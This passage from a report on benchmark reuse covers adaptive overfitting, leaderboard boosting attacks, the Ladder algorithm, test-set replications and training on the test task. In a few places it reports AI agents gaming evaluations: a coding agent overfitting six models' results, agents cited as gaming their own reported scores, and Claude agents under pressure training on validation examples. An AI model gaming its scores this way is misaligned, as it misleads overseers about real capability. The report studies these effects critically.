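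Without reading a question or seeing a correct answer, the attacker learned enough about the hidden answers from the 500 scores to gain seven points. A search of the training data for test items would find nothing, because there is no training data. In Blum and Hardt's original version, the attacker discards the losing sheets instead of reversing them, which would give about 55% here.

For *k* submissions, the vote's expected excess is roughly (1/π)√(*k*/*n*) when *k* is much smaller than *n*. The next table compares this excess with the two effects that apply to models fixed in advance, again with 10,000 questions.

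| Random sheets submitted | 95% limit for models fixed in advance | Average luck of the best sheet | Excess of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 points | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| 2,000 | 2.4 points | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 1.9 | 28.8 |

On a test of this size, picking the luckiest answer sheet barely inflates the score. The score rises much more when many slightly lucky sheets are combined by vote, even though only the final submission, the vote itself, depends on earlier scores.

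Rounding the scores is a weak defence. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when the published scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*, which is a full point here. Kaggle, which hosts prediction competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, much finer than that. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites work showing that tests with many possible answers per question leave less room for such attacks.

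An honest team can follow much the same procedure with real changes to a model instead of coin flips. Suppose Heron's engineers try 500 small changes to the training recipe, keep each one that raises the score, and combine those they kept. If most of the changes have no real effect, the team will keep about 250, mostly by luck, and the lucky gains will add up in the combined score. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives a similar example. An analyst checks whether each of many attributes has a positive or negative average in the data, then builds a linear model from the signs. The model appears to perform well on that data even when the attributes are pure noise, and its apparent quality grows with the square root of the number of attributes.

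### What adaptivity costs in general

That paper founded the field of adaptive data analysis, which studies how to draw valid conclusions when earlier results influence later questions. The field's basic unit is the statistical query, a request for the population average of some quantity between 0 and 1. A model's score on fresh data is one such average. The central problem is how many test items an organiser needs to answer *k* queries, each to within a tolerance τ, when the person asking may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers.

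If the queries are fixed in advance, the number of items needed grows only with log *k*. At a tolerance of three points, the bound above requires about 5,500 items for 500 models and 6,800 for 5,000. If the queries are adaptive and the organiser returns exact test averages, the boosting attack makes the number grow in proportion to *k*. Keeping the test score of the attack's vote within three points of its true accuracy takes about 56,000 items for 500 submissions and 560,000 for 5,000.

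The organiser can do much better by adding random noise to every answer. This seems perverse, since it makes each score less accurate. But an attacker on the 10,000-question test is looking for fluctuations of half a point, and noise with a standard deviation of two points largely hides them. Many sheets that look lucky are now unlucky ones with favourable noise, and the vote's real excess on the test falls from 7.1 points to 1.7. If the noise has standard deviation *s*, well above the natural fluctuations, the excess is about

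$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{2\pi\,n\,s}$$

To hold this constant, the organiser needs a test that grows with √*k* instead of *k*.

Dwork and colleagues prove that about √*k* items, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for an organiser who adds noise to the answers, against any attacker. Their proof uses differential privacy, which was originally designed to protect people whose records are in a database. It requires that replacing any one record barely changes the probability of any answer. A developer who sees only such answers cannot learn much about individual test items, and so cannot tailor a model to them. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) proves a matching lower limit, showing that in general no method can work with fewer than order √*k* items.

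The two rates differ greatly, since going from a thousand queries to a million multiplies √*k* by about 32 but only doubles log *k*. The √*k* rate is still useful, though. According to Google Research, the number of safe uses of a test set grows roughly as the square of its size. These results describe growth and leave the constants unspecified, so they don't show how many times a particular benchmark can be used safely.

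The number of test items needed also depends on how adaptive the queries are. If the developer submits them in *r* batches and looks at results only between batches, about *r* log *k* items are enough. An organiser who knew where the batches began could use a separate set of items for each. The boosting attack has two batches, so scoring the final vote on a separate set of 5,000 questions would have exposed it.

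In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) turned the theory into a tool called Thresholdout. The developer works freely on the training data and submits each finding for checking. If the result on the held-out data is close to the result on the training data, Thresholdout confirms this and discloses nothing more. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with noise added. A developer whose results usually hold up therefore uses up very little of the test set. The number of checks can be exponential in *n*, provided the developer overfits no more than about *n*² times.

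### The Ladder

A competition organiser needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far, not for every submission. Blum and Hardt base their algorithm, the Ladder, on this weaker requirement. The organiser chooses a step size η, say five points, and handles each submission as follows.

1. Compute the submission's score on the hidden test, without disclosing it.
2. Compare it with the best score published so far.
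3. If the new score is higher by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

A developer whose submission falls short learns only that it did not clearly beat the record.

The proof that this works again uses the list of models that the developer might have built. Dwork and colleagues observe that if all the feedback so far fits into *k* bits, there are at most 2<sup>k</sup> possible histories, and a union bound over all of them is still valid. In the boosting attack, the attacker uses one bit about each of the 500 sheets, which records whether it scored above or below 50%. A union bound over the 2<sup>500</sup> possible final votes guarantees an error below 13 points. The attack produces an error more than half that large, so the square-root growth is not just the result of a loose proof.

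The Ladder makes the list much shorter. With a step of five points, there are only 21 possible published scores between 0% and 100%, and the record can only rise, so the organiser can publish a new score at most 21 times, however many submissions arrive. The submissions that set records and the scores they received are enough to describe the whole history. The number of such histories therefore grows roughly as *k*<sup>21</sup> rather than 2<sup>*k*</sup>, and its logarithm is about 21 log *k*. The union bound then gives an error that depends on *k* only through its logarithm, as it does for models fixed in advance.

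This guarantee is loose. With 10,000 items and 500 submissions, the count in Blum and Hardt's proof gives a maximum error of about 16 points, which is too large to be useful. But the bound grows slowly, reaching only about 20 points for five million submissions, by which time exact scores would have let the coin-flipper reach 100%. The Ladder does far better against the actual attack than the bound suggests. In a random sequence of 500 sheets, only about seven set a new record, even if the organiser requires no minimum step. A majority vote of those seven gains about two points, little more than the luckiest sheet alone.

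A large step hides real improvements, but a small one allows more releases. With the best compromise, the worst-case error shrinks as *n*<sup>−1/3</sup>, compared with *n*<sup>−1/2</sup> for fixed models, so halving the error takes eight times as many items instead of four. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate to *n*<sup>−0.4</sup> by adding randomness. For practical use, Blum and Hardt suggest a version that sets the step automatically, requiring a submission to beat the record by one standard error of the difference between the two.

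They tried this version in a simulated boosting attack on 4,000 hidden labels. The ordinary leaderboard's error grew quickly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected by chance from random submissions. They also reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, with a few swaps between neighbours in the top ten. Because the contest had seen little overfitting, this result shows that the Ladder did no harm there but doesn't show that it was needed.

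An entrant with several accounts can weaken the protection, because the simplest version keeps a separate record for each account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt propose keeping a record for each place on the leaderboard instead of each team.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that rewrite their own prompts or code and test every revision on the same benchmark. Its proposed method, REUSE, tells the agent only whether each revision was accepted. It divides the permitted risk of error among all possible sequences of acceptances and rejections, so each test remains valid whichever sequence occurs.

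The Ladder may also explain why real benchmarks have stayed reliable despite heavy use. Blum and Hardt point out that researchers who react only when a result clearly beats the previous best "effectively simulate our algorithm", even if the organiser publishes every score. This would fit the mild overfitting that researchers have observed on ImageNet and that *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports from more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. There are rival explanations, such as the small amount of information needed to describe a typical model.

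### When there are many ways to be best

The Ladder's proof relies on there being a single best score to beat. Language model benchmarks often combine several tasks, and users weight them differently. A software company may care mostly about coding, while a school may care about maths and reading. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out how this affects the guarantee.

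Consider three models that arrive in order, tested on maths and coding.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Weighting that makes it the new best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | |
| Second | 60% | 60% | Equal weights: 60 against 50 |
| Third | 10% | 90% | Coding only: 90 against 60 |

On a leaderboard with equal weights, the third model would not have set a record, so the organiser would not have revealed its score. If users can choose their own weights, each new model beats all the earlier ones by at least ten points for some user, so the organiser has to publish something about each one.

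Allouah and Duchi define the frontier capacity of a benchmark as the largest number of models that can become best in turn, each by a fixed margin under some permitted weighting of the criteria. With a single ranking, the capacity is about one divided by the margin, which is why the Ladder works. If users may weight *d* criteria however they like, the capacity can grow exponentially with *d*, so about log *k* criteria are enough for all *k* submissions to set records.

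Every record gives the developer information. In the proof, the attacker attaches each query to a model whose task scores guarantee that it ranks first under a particular weighting. The published best score then reveals the answer to the query, so the leaderboard works like an ordinary query-answering service, and the required test size grows with √*k*. This happens once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log *k*. For any fixed number of criteria, the required test size still grows with log *k*.

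Naming only the winner and withholding the scores doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can submit two models together, one with the unknown average and one with a known score, and see which wins. Repeating this with higher or lower known scores narrows down the average. Limiting the weightings is more effective. If users may rank models on only one criterion at a time, the √*k* penalty returns only when the number of criteria is of the same order as *k*.

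The constant in "some constant times log *k*" matters in practice. The base-2 logarithm of 4,096 is 12, but in a simulation with 4,096 submissions, Allouah and Duchi's construction needed 36 criteria before every random fluctuation became visible. Other constructions may need fewer, but the theorem does not establish that a benchmark with a dozen tasks is unsafe.

### An attack on four language model benchmarks

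Allouah and Duchi therefore also attacked real benchmarks, using archived results for each question. They used two versions of Stanford's HELM (Capabilities and Lite), an early version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions. They divided each benchmark's questions into a small set for planning the attack, a test set reused for feedback, and a held-out set for checking the outcome.

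The attack works on the same principle as the coin-flipping one, but it uses routers instead of answer sheets. A router sends each prompt to one of two existing models.

1. Pick two good models, A and B, that tend to fail on different questions.
2. Create thousands of routers, each of which assigns every prompt to A or B at random, and submit them.
3. Keep the routers whose published results look good.
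4. Build a final router that sends each prompt to whichever model most of the kept routers chose, and submit it.

Random routing uses no information about which model suits which prompt, so a random router that beats the average score of A and B on the test does so by luck.

The experimenters compared two kinds of restricted feedback. Under scalar feedback, the attacker sees an overall score only when it sets a new record, much as on the Ladder but without a minimum step. Under Pareto feedback, the attacker sees a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission did at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. The budget was 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for the other benchmarks. They ran each attack 250 times with different splits between reused and held-out items.

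In the next table, the score gap is the largest difference during a run between the best published score and the best score on held-out items. The table gives the 90th percentile of this gap across runs. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the genuine models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused items | Score gap, Pareto | Score gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
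|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 | 100% | 61% |

Task-level feedback made the attack stronger on every benchmark. On HELM Lite, the attacker saw results for almost 13,000 routers under Pareto feedback but hardly ever saw any under scalar feedback. No final router came first on the held-out items. On HELM Capabilities under Pareto feedback, the final router's average rank was 1.3 on the reused items and 5.7 on the held-out ones. A rank of 5.7 is about what one would expect from a random mixture of A and B, which rank seventh and third on the full benchmark.

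The false-winner rates under Pareto feedback equal the share of runs in which the attacker had learned the task scores of both A and B, which it needed to judge the routers, so the attack seems to have succeeded whenever it had these scores.

Scalar feedback was also unsafe, except on HELM Lite. On the other three benchmarks, the attacker saw only about two record-setting routers per run and so had little to combine. Most of the false winners there probably reflect the winner's curse among thousands of random routers, made worse by small test sets. When Allouah and Duchi required a router on HELM Capabilities to beat all earlier submissions by more than half a point, the false-winner rate fell from 56% to 8% under scalar feedback, but only from 93% to 67% under Pareto feedback, where the improvement could be on any weighting of the tasks. Larger thresholds lowered the rates further, but eventually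 hid genuine improvements and made the published scores less accurate.

The experiment establishes that the weakness exists on real benchmarks with only five to ten tasks, but it is poor evidence of how much ordinary developers overfit. Tens of thousands of submissions is a lot for a public leaderboard, and the routers were designed so that any gain came from luck alone. Engineers usually have some reason for the changes they try, and a real improvement of two points is easier to find from scores than a fluctuation of half a point. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development runs into the problem.

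A company like Heron's is, however, less protected in one respect than the attack assumes, because feedback can be restricted only when someone else holds the test. MMLU's questions and answers are public, so a developer can score every checkpoint on every subject as often as it likes, without the Ladder limiting the feedback. Whether it overfits then depends on how its engineers use the scores. To check for overfitting, Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons guided later models and testing whether the gains persist on fresh items.

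## Repeated feedback from the same test: what experiments find

The coin-flipping attack gains seven points from 500 scores, but nobody develops real models that way. To measure the effect of ordinary development, researchers need new test items on which no developer has had feedback. Several teams have obtained such items for heavily used benchmarks and found that reuse had inflated scores by a few points at most, often by less than one, and had barely changed the rankings.

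### New test sets for old benchmarks

By 2019, researchers had competed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years, often tuning models on the same images they used to report results. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt both test sets as faithfully as they could. They took 2,000 new images from the collection that had supplied CIFAR-10, and 10,000 new photographs from Flickr to match ImageNet's source. Human labellers followed the original instructions to pick out the valid images. The team then scored models from a decade of research on both the old and new images.

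| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every model did worse on the new images, but the newest models lost the least and the ranking hardly changed. If ten years of overfitting had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most feedback to draw on. On CIFAR-10, a model's new score was about 1.69 times its old score minus 72.7, so an improvement from 90% to 95% on the old test corresponds to one from 79% to 88% on the new test. On ImageNet, each point gained on the old test corresponded to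 1.11 points on the new one.

These slopes are inflated because a model near 100% has little room left to gain on the easier test. Recht and colleagues also convert percentages into standard deviations of a normal distribution, which removes much of this effect. On that scale, the slope between the weakest and best models in the table is about 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for ImageNet, so the gains carried over almost in full but did not grow.

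Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder. They tested this on ImageNet using the share of crowd workers who agreed that a picture showed the object in its label. Accuracy fell by about 12 points on a set of pictures with an average agreement of 73%, close to the 71% for the original test. It fell by only 3 points on a set with 85% agreement, and was 2 points higher than on the original test on a set with 93% agreement. All three sets contained correctly labelled pictures from the same pool.

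Even the closest match was flawed because only about ten workers judged each picture. This made the agreement figures noisy, and pictures that seemed to match the original ones were often harder than their figures suggested. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured agreement again and corrected for this bias. Only about 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Adaptive overfitting could account for some of the rest. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot rule out overfitting that lowers every model's new score by the same amount.

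Miller (2022) extended the approach to language in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* by rebuilding the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages. Miller found no sign of adaptive overfitting after more than five years of heavy reuse, but scores dropped considerably on passages from sources other than Wikipedia.

### Kaggle's private scores

A rebuilt test always differs a little from the original. Kaggle's competitions mostly avoid this problem because the company normally splits one set of test items at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest but their private scores only at the end. The difference between a submission's two scores therefore estimates its adaptive overfitting.

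*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* made this comparison for 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was under two points, and the private average was higher about as often as the public one. Of the five with larger differences, one had split its data non-randomly, one had drawn its data from only seven people, and three had a public or private test of about 200 items or fewer.

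The most popular of the 34 contests received 35,247 submissions on a public test of 249,344 items. An attacker with that many submissions to a yes-or-no test of the same size could gain about 12 points by the coin-flipping method. In the actual contest, public and private scores were nearly the same, even among the top tenth of submissions. In another large contest, the top submissions' public scores were about one point too high. Using finer statistical tests, the researchers found more discrepancies than chance would produce, especially among the leaders, so some overfitting probably occurred. They suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum. They did not analyse changes in rank, because noise alone can reorder contestants whose scores are nearly equal.

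### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Textbooks forbid choosing a model's settings by its test score, but developers do it anyway. RoBERTa's developers kept the checkpoint of their 2019 language model that scored best on a set of questions, then reported results on the same set. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured how much this practice inflates scores. Each run of the experiment had four steps.

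1. Split the data at random into a training set and equally large validation and test sets.
2. Draw 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and train a model with each.
3. Pick the model with the best validation score and, separately, the model with the best test score.
4. Compare the test scores of the two picks.

They carried out 30 runs for each of eight model designs on five benchmarks, which required 36,000 trained models. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, a small synthetic task called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks: MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same), RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). They define the overfitting gap as

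$$\Delta=A(\lambda_{\text{test}},D_{\text{test}})-A(\lambda_{\text{val}},D_{\text{test}})$$

where *A* is accuracy, *D*<sub>test</sub> is the test set, and λ<sub>test</sub> and λ<sub>val</sub> are the settings picked on the test and validation sets. The gap can't be negative, since λ<sub>test</sub> has the highest test score of the 30. The validation and test sets are interchangeable, so the two picks should do equally well on fresh data on average. The average gap therefore measures how far tuning on the test set inflates the score.

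| Benchmark | Test items | Runs with zero gap | Average gap | Run-to-run standard deviation | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 41.2% | 1.1 points | 2.2 points | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 48.3% | 0.12 | 0.25 | None |
| MRPC | 750 | 12.9% | 1.3 | 1.3 | One swap of neighbours |
| RTE | 509 | 25.8% | 1.8 | 2.3 | None |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 20.0% | 0.6 | 0.9 | One swap of neighbours |

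Where the gap was zero, the same model had almost always scored best on both the validation and test sets. The gaps are also well below the values of about 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on MRPC that the winner's curse formula gives for 30 equally good, independent candidates. Some settings really were better than others, and much of the chance variation in the models' scores was shared.

In 35 of the 40 combinations of design and benchmark, the average gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation. The gap still matters because it always favours whoever tunes on the test, whereas run-to-run variation comes largely from which items happen to be in the test set and averages out over many comparisons.

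The rankings held because every design received a similar boost. They can change if only one developer tunes on the test set. On MRPC, BERT-base ranks seventh of eight when every model is tuned on validation data, but it would rise to fifth if it alone were tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on test data if they say so openly. That is reasonable when every model in a comparison is tuned this way to the same extent, but a reader who sees only a launch announcement can't check that.

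They also scored the selected CIFAR-10 models on the images that Recht and colleagues had collected. The models tuned on the test set averaged 86.12% and those tuned on validation data 86.16%, so the advantage had disappeared.

The experimenters drew all 30 settings before seeing any score, so the experiment measures the winner's curse but not adaptive reuse. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a search that learns from its results could overfit more, and that a single search doesn't show the cumulative effect of many groups using the same test for years.

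### Why the worst case doesn't happen

Besides the Ladder-like caution that Blum and Hardt point to, three explanations concern the models and the tests, and all of them could be true at once.

One is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. In the formula for shared luck, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which cuts the winner's curse by more than a third.

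A test can also be reused more times when the models make similar predictions. For models fixed in advance, the standard bound allows about 257,000 to be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 images with at most a 5% risk that any score is off by more than a percentage point. Accounting for similarity allows four times as many. Mania and colleagues found similar agreement among models from an automated search that used earlier results to decide what to try next, so similarity isn't confined to searches planned in advance.

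Gaming a test through repeated submissions is also harder when each question has more possible answers. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes-or-no question, but rules out only one of 1,000 classes on ImageNet. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that with *m* equally likely answers, an attacker needs at least on the order of *m* times as many submissions to gain the same amount as on a yes-or-no test. The paper's best attack on ImageNet gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. With the same number of submissions, an attack using random guesses would gain about 10 points on a yes-or-no test of the same size.

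The protection shrinks when the attacker starts with a good model, which may narrow 1,000 classes down to two plausible ones. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU has only four options per question. A maths test that requires a written number should be harder to attack this way.

The remaining explanation is that successful models have short descriptions. Suppose *b* bits are enough to specify any model the developer might submit. There are then at most 2<sup>b</sup> such models, and substituting this number into the bound for fixed models gives

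$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound is useless if *b* counts every parameter of a neural network. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) instead count the bits needed to tell a referee how to train an equally good model. They imagine that this referee knew everything about the field when the test set was created but has been asleep since. The instructions can therefore mention momentum, an older training technique, by name, but they must explain batch normalisation, which researchers invented later and may have adopted because it did well on this test.

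By this count, ResNet-152 takes between 426 and 1,032 bits to describe, depending on how one encodes English and whether the referee already knows the 2012 model AlexNet. Its measured error on ImageNet is 4.49%, counting an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses. A sharper version of the bound puts its error on fresh data below 7.4% with the shortest description and below 9.5% with the longest. These limits are far above the measured error but informative, unlike the worst-case bound for adaptive reuse.

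### Thirty-two tokens to describe a model

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* replaced the imaginary referee with an AI agent. A Claude agent, the "explorer", tried to improve a model over up to several hundred rounds, seeing only that model's validation score. Another agent compressed the winning strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or fragments of words). A new agent, the "reproducer", then had to train a model from this prompt and the training data, without access to the explorer's code or any validation scores. If the reproducer did as well, the explorer's success could not have depended on much detailed information about the validation set.

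The experiments covered eight datasets, including image recognition, language modelling and census records. The reproducer beat the explorer's validation result or came within 5% of it at 38 of 41 checkpoints. With an empty prompt, it did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompt's few tokens carried useful information. For one language model, even 16 tokens were enough, but performance fell sharply at eight.

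The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the bound for a 32-token prompt is about 20 points, and it applies to the reproducer's model, not the explorer's. The case for short descriptions therefore rests mainly on the experiment.

In a separate experiment, the explorer was told after each attempt only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of replies can lead to the seventh improvement. A union bound over these sequences, with allowance for the earlier checkpoints, limits the error to 4.7 points on 5,000 items. On the five classification datasets, the measured differences between validation and held-out scores were at most 1.9 points. On all eight datasets, explorers with this one-bit feedback did as well on held-out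 data as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. The exact scores, which the coin-flipping attack exploits, did little to help explorers find real improvements.

The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit by telling them to maximise validation accuracy above all else and giving them the validation examples. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set, from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. Validation results were more than 10% better than held-out results at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints and at six of the other 64. Failure to reproduce is therefore a good sign of this kind of overfitting.

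In these runs, the agents trained directly on the validation examples, which is contamination rather than learning from scores. The researchers changed the instructions and the agents' access to those examples at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show whether an agent under the same pressure would overfit if it saw only scores.

Another weakness is that Claude, unlike Rip van Winkle, has presumably read years of papers about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A short prompt can lead it to use lessons that researchers learned from those tests, so the 32 tokens may understate how much the strategy draws on the benchmark. One of the eight datasets, on gene expression, was synthetic and had no such literature to recall. The reproducer succeeded at all four checkpoints on that dataset.

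### From image classifiers to frontier models

These findings are good evidence about large tests. If Heron's engineers use a benchmark of more than 10,000 items to choose between ordinary changes to the recipe, the resulting scores are probably inflated by about a point or less. Most of these changes, such as adding more code to the data, can also be described briefly.

Repeated feedback is riskier with small tests, as a failed experiment in *cua-speedrun* (2026) illustrates. The aim was to estimate an AI agent's score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. The researchers asked a coding agent to find the best method of choosing the tasks and predicting the full score, and told it only each method's error on results from six models. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the coding agent could not access, the error rose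 from 3.90 to 4.00. The coding agent was not told to cheat, but with only six models to learn from, it overfitted almost completely.

Long automated searches may cause more trouble than the experiments with Claude suggest. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that do machine learning research, cites earlier tests on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions. When experimenters picked each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the difference to agents that game their own reported scores and to long searches that make the validation set less reliable through repeated use. Some of the difference must come from picking submissions that scored well on the test by luck, so the figure overstates the harm from reuse.

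Frontier developers have stronger incentives to score well than the academics who competed on ImageNet, and they can run far larger automated searches. Many benchmarks also publish their questions and answers, so developers have the same access as the agents that overfitted. Training costs limit how many full-size models a company can compare, but small trial models and new prompts cost little.

The largest difference is in the training data. Fregonara and colleagues gave all the models in a comparison the same data, and the Claude agents worked mostly from fixed training sets. A company building a language model can choose data that resembles the test, and these experiments leave out the effect of that choice.

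## Training models for the tested tasks

Until about 2020, most language benchmarks came with a training set as well as a test set. Developers fine-tuned each model on the training set before comparing scores, so every model had the same preparation. OpenAI's GPT-3 popularised putting a few worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Many influential benchmarks now consist only of test items and a scoring rule, and developers train on whatever data they like.

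### From leaked items to chosen data

The most direct way to prepare a model for a benchmark is to train it on the test items. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in the reinforcement-learning data. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic puzzles, and the Olmo team had reported scores on it. The team has since fixed the error.

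Training data can also contain reworded versions of test items. MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's training data includes a function that does the same job with different names and comments. Spiesberger and colleagues call this soft contamination. Using language models as judges, they found such equivalents for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in the test set of CodeForces, which covers competitive programming. Developers usually filter training data by matching strings of text. Together, the filters the researchers tried removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Such duplicates don't indicate bad intent, since any large collection of code probably includes a function for flattening lists.

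A developer can also train a model on the kind of task that a benchmark tests without using any of the test items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) gives the example of StableLM 2, whose developers rewrote some of its pretraining data to look more like question answering.

A less direct method is to choose general training text by its effect on benchmark scores. Google and Meta settled the pretraining mixtures of Gemma and Llama 3 after extensive trials that compared mixtures in this way. Mixtures with more text resembling the tests tend to score best, so developers can end up selecting such text without looking for it.

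Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues coined the term "training on the test task", which covers both adding similar tasks to the training data and selecting that data by benchmark results. They are concerned that some models have had much more of this training than others, though they don't consider the training itself malpractice and doubt that anyone could prevent it.

### The November 2023 divide

To measure the effect, the researchers compared 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because technical reports from late 2023 onwards begin to mention practices such as adding instructions and answers to the pretraining data. Moving the date by a few months did not change the findings.

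Newer models might score higher simply because their developers spent more on training. The researchers therefore estimated each model's pretraining compute *C*, as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and fitted the equation

$$A=\alpha\,\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\gamma N+r+\varepsilon$$

Here *A* is accuracy, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, *c*<sub>e</sub> is the log compute at which models begin to beat guessing, and ε is noise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so γ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

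The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same practice questions and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage almost disappeared, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The older models gained far more from the training, which suggests that the newer ones had already had a lot of similar training.

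The team also created the advantage artificially by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same practice data. The copies outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had, and this lead also vanished once every model had trained on that data.

The newer models' advantage on MMLU depended largely on the question format. MMLU normally lists four options, and the model picks one. In a cloze test, the model sees only the question, and the tester checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. When the researchers ran MMLU as a cloze test, the newer models' advantage was small and not significant. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally use the cloze format and showed no advantage for newer models, but a large one appeared when the researchers rewrote them in MMLU's format. So the newer models were mostly better at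 answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more. Leaked MMLU answers could not explain the advantage on ARC and HellaSwag.

The GSM8K result has a more generous reading. Working through a word problem is a useful skill, and the older models may have learned it from the 600,000 practice problems. If so, the equal scores after practice show that the skill was easy to teach, not that the newer models lacked it. Anyone who used both generations without further training would have found the newer ones better at arithmetic.

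Differences in how much models have trained for the tested tasks change rankings a lot, whereas tuning on the test set barely changed them in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments. After all 56 models received equal fine-tuning, the average model moved 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved 21. Equal fine-tuning also shrank the newer models' estimated progress, measured as the improvement in the best score available at each level of compute, to about a sixth of its original size.

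Training on the tested task also affects emergence, in which models seem to acquire an ability suddenly at a certain scale. The older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10<sup>22</sup> training operations. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they began to do so at about 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>. This means that much smaller models already had some of the knowledge the test was supposed to detect.

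### Does practice transfer?

Spiesberger and colleagues later examined how far such gains extend. They split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half, and tested it on the other half and on a related benchmark. The table shows one type of rewording for each of the three benchmarks.

| Reworded items from | Other half, before | Other half, after | Related benchmark, before | Related benchmark, after |
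|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (long reasoning puzzles) | 66.0% | 86.2% | 28.3% | 29.3% |
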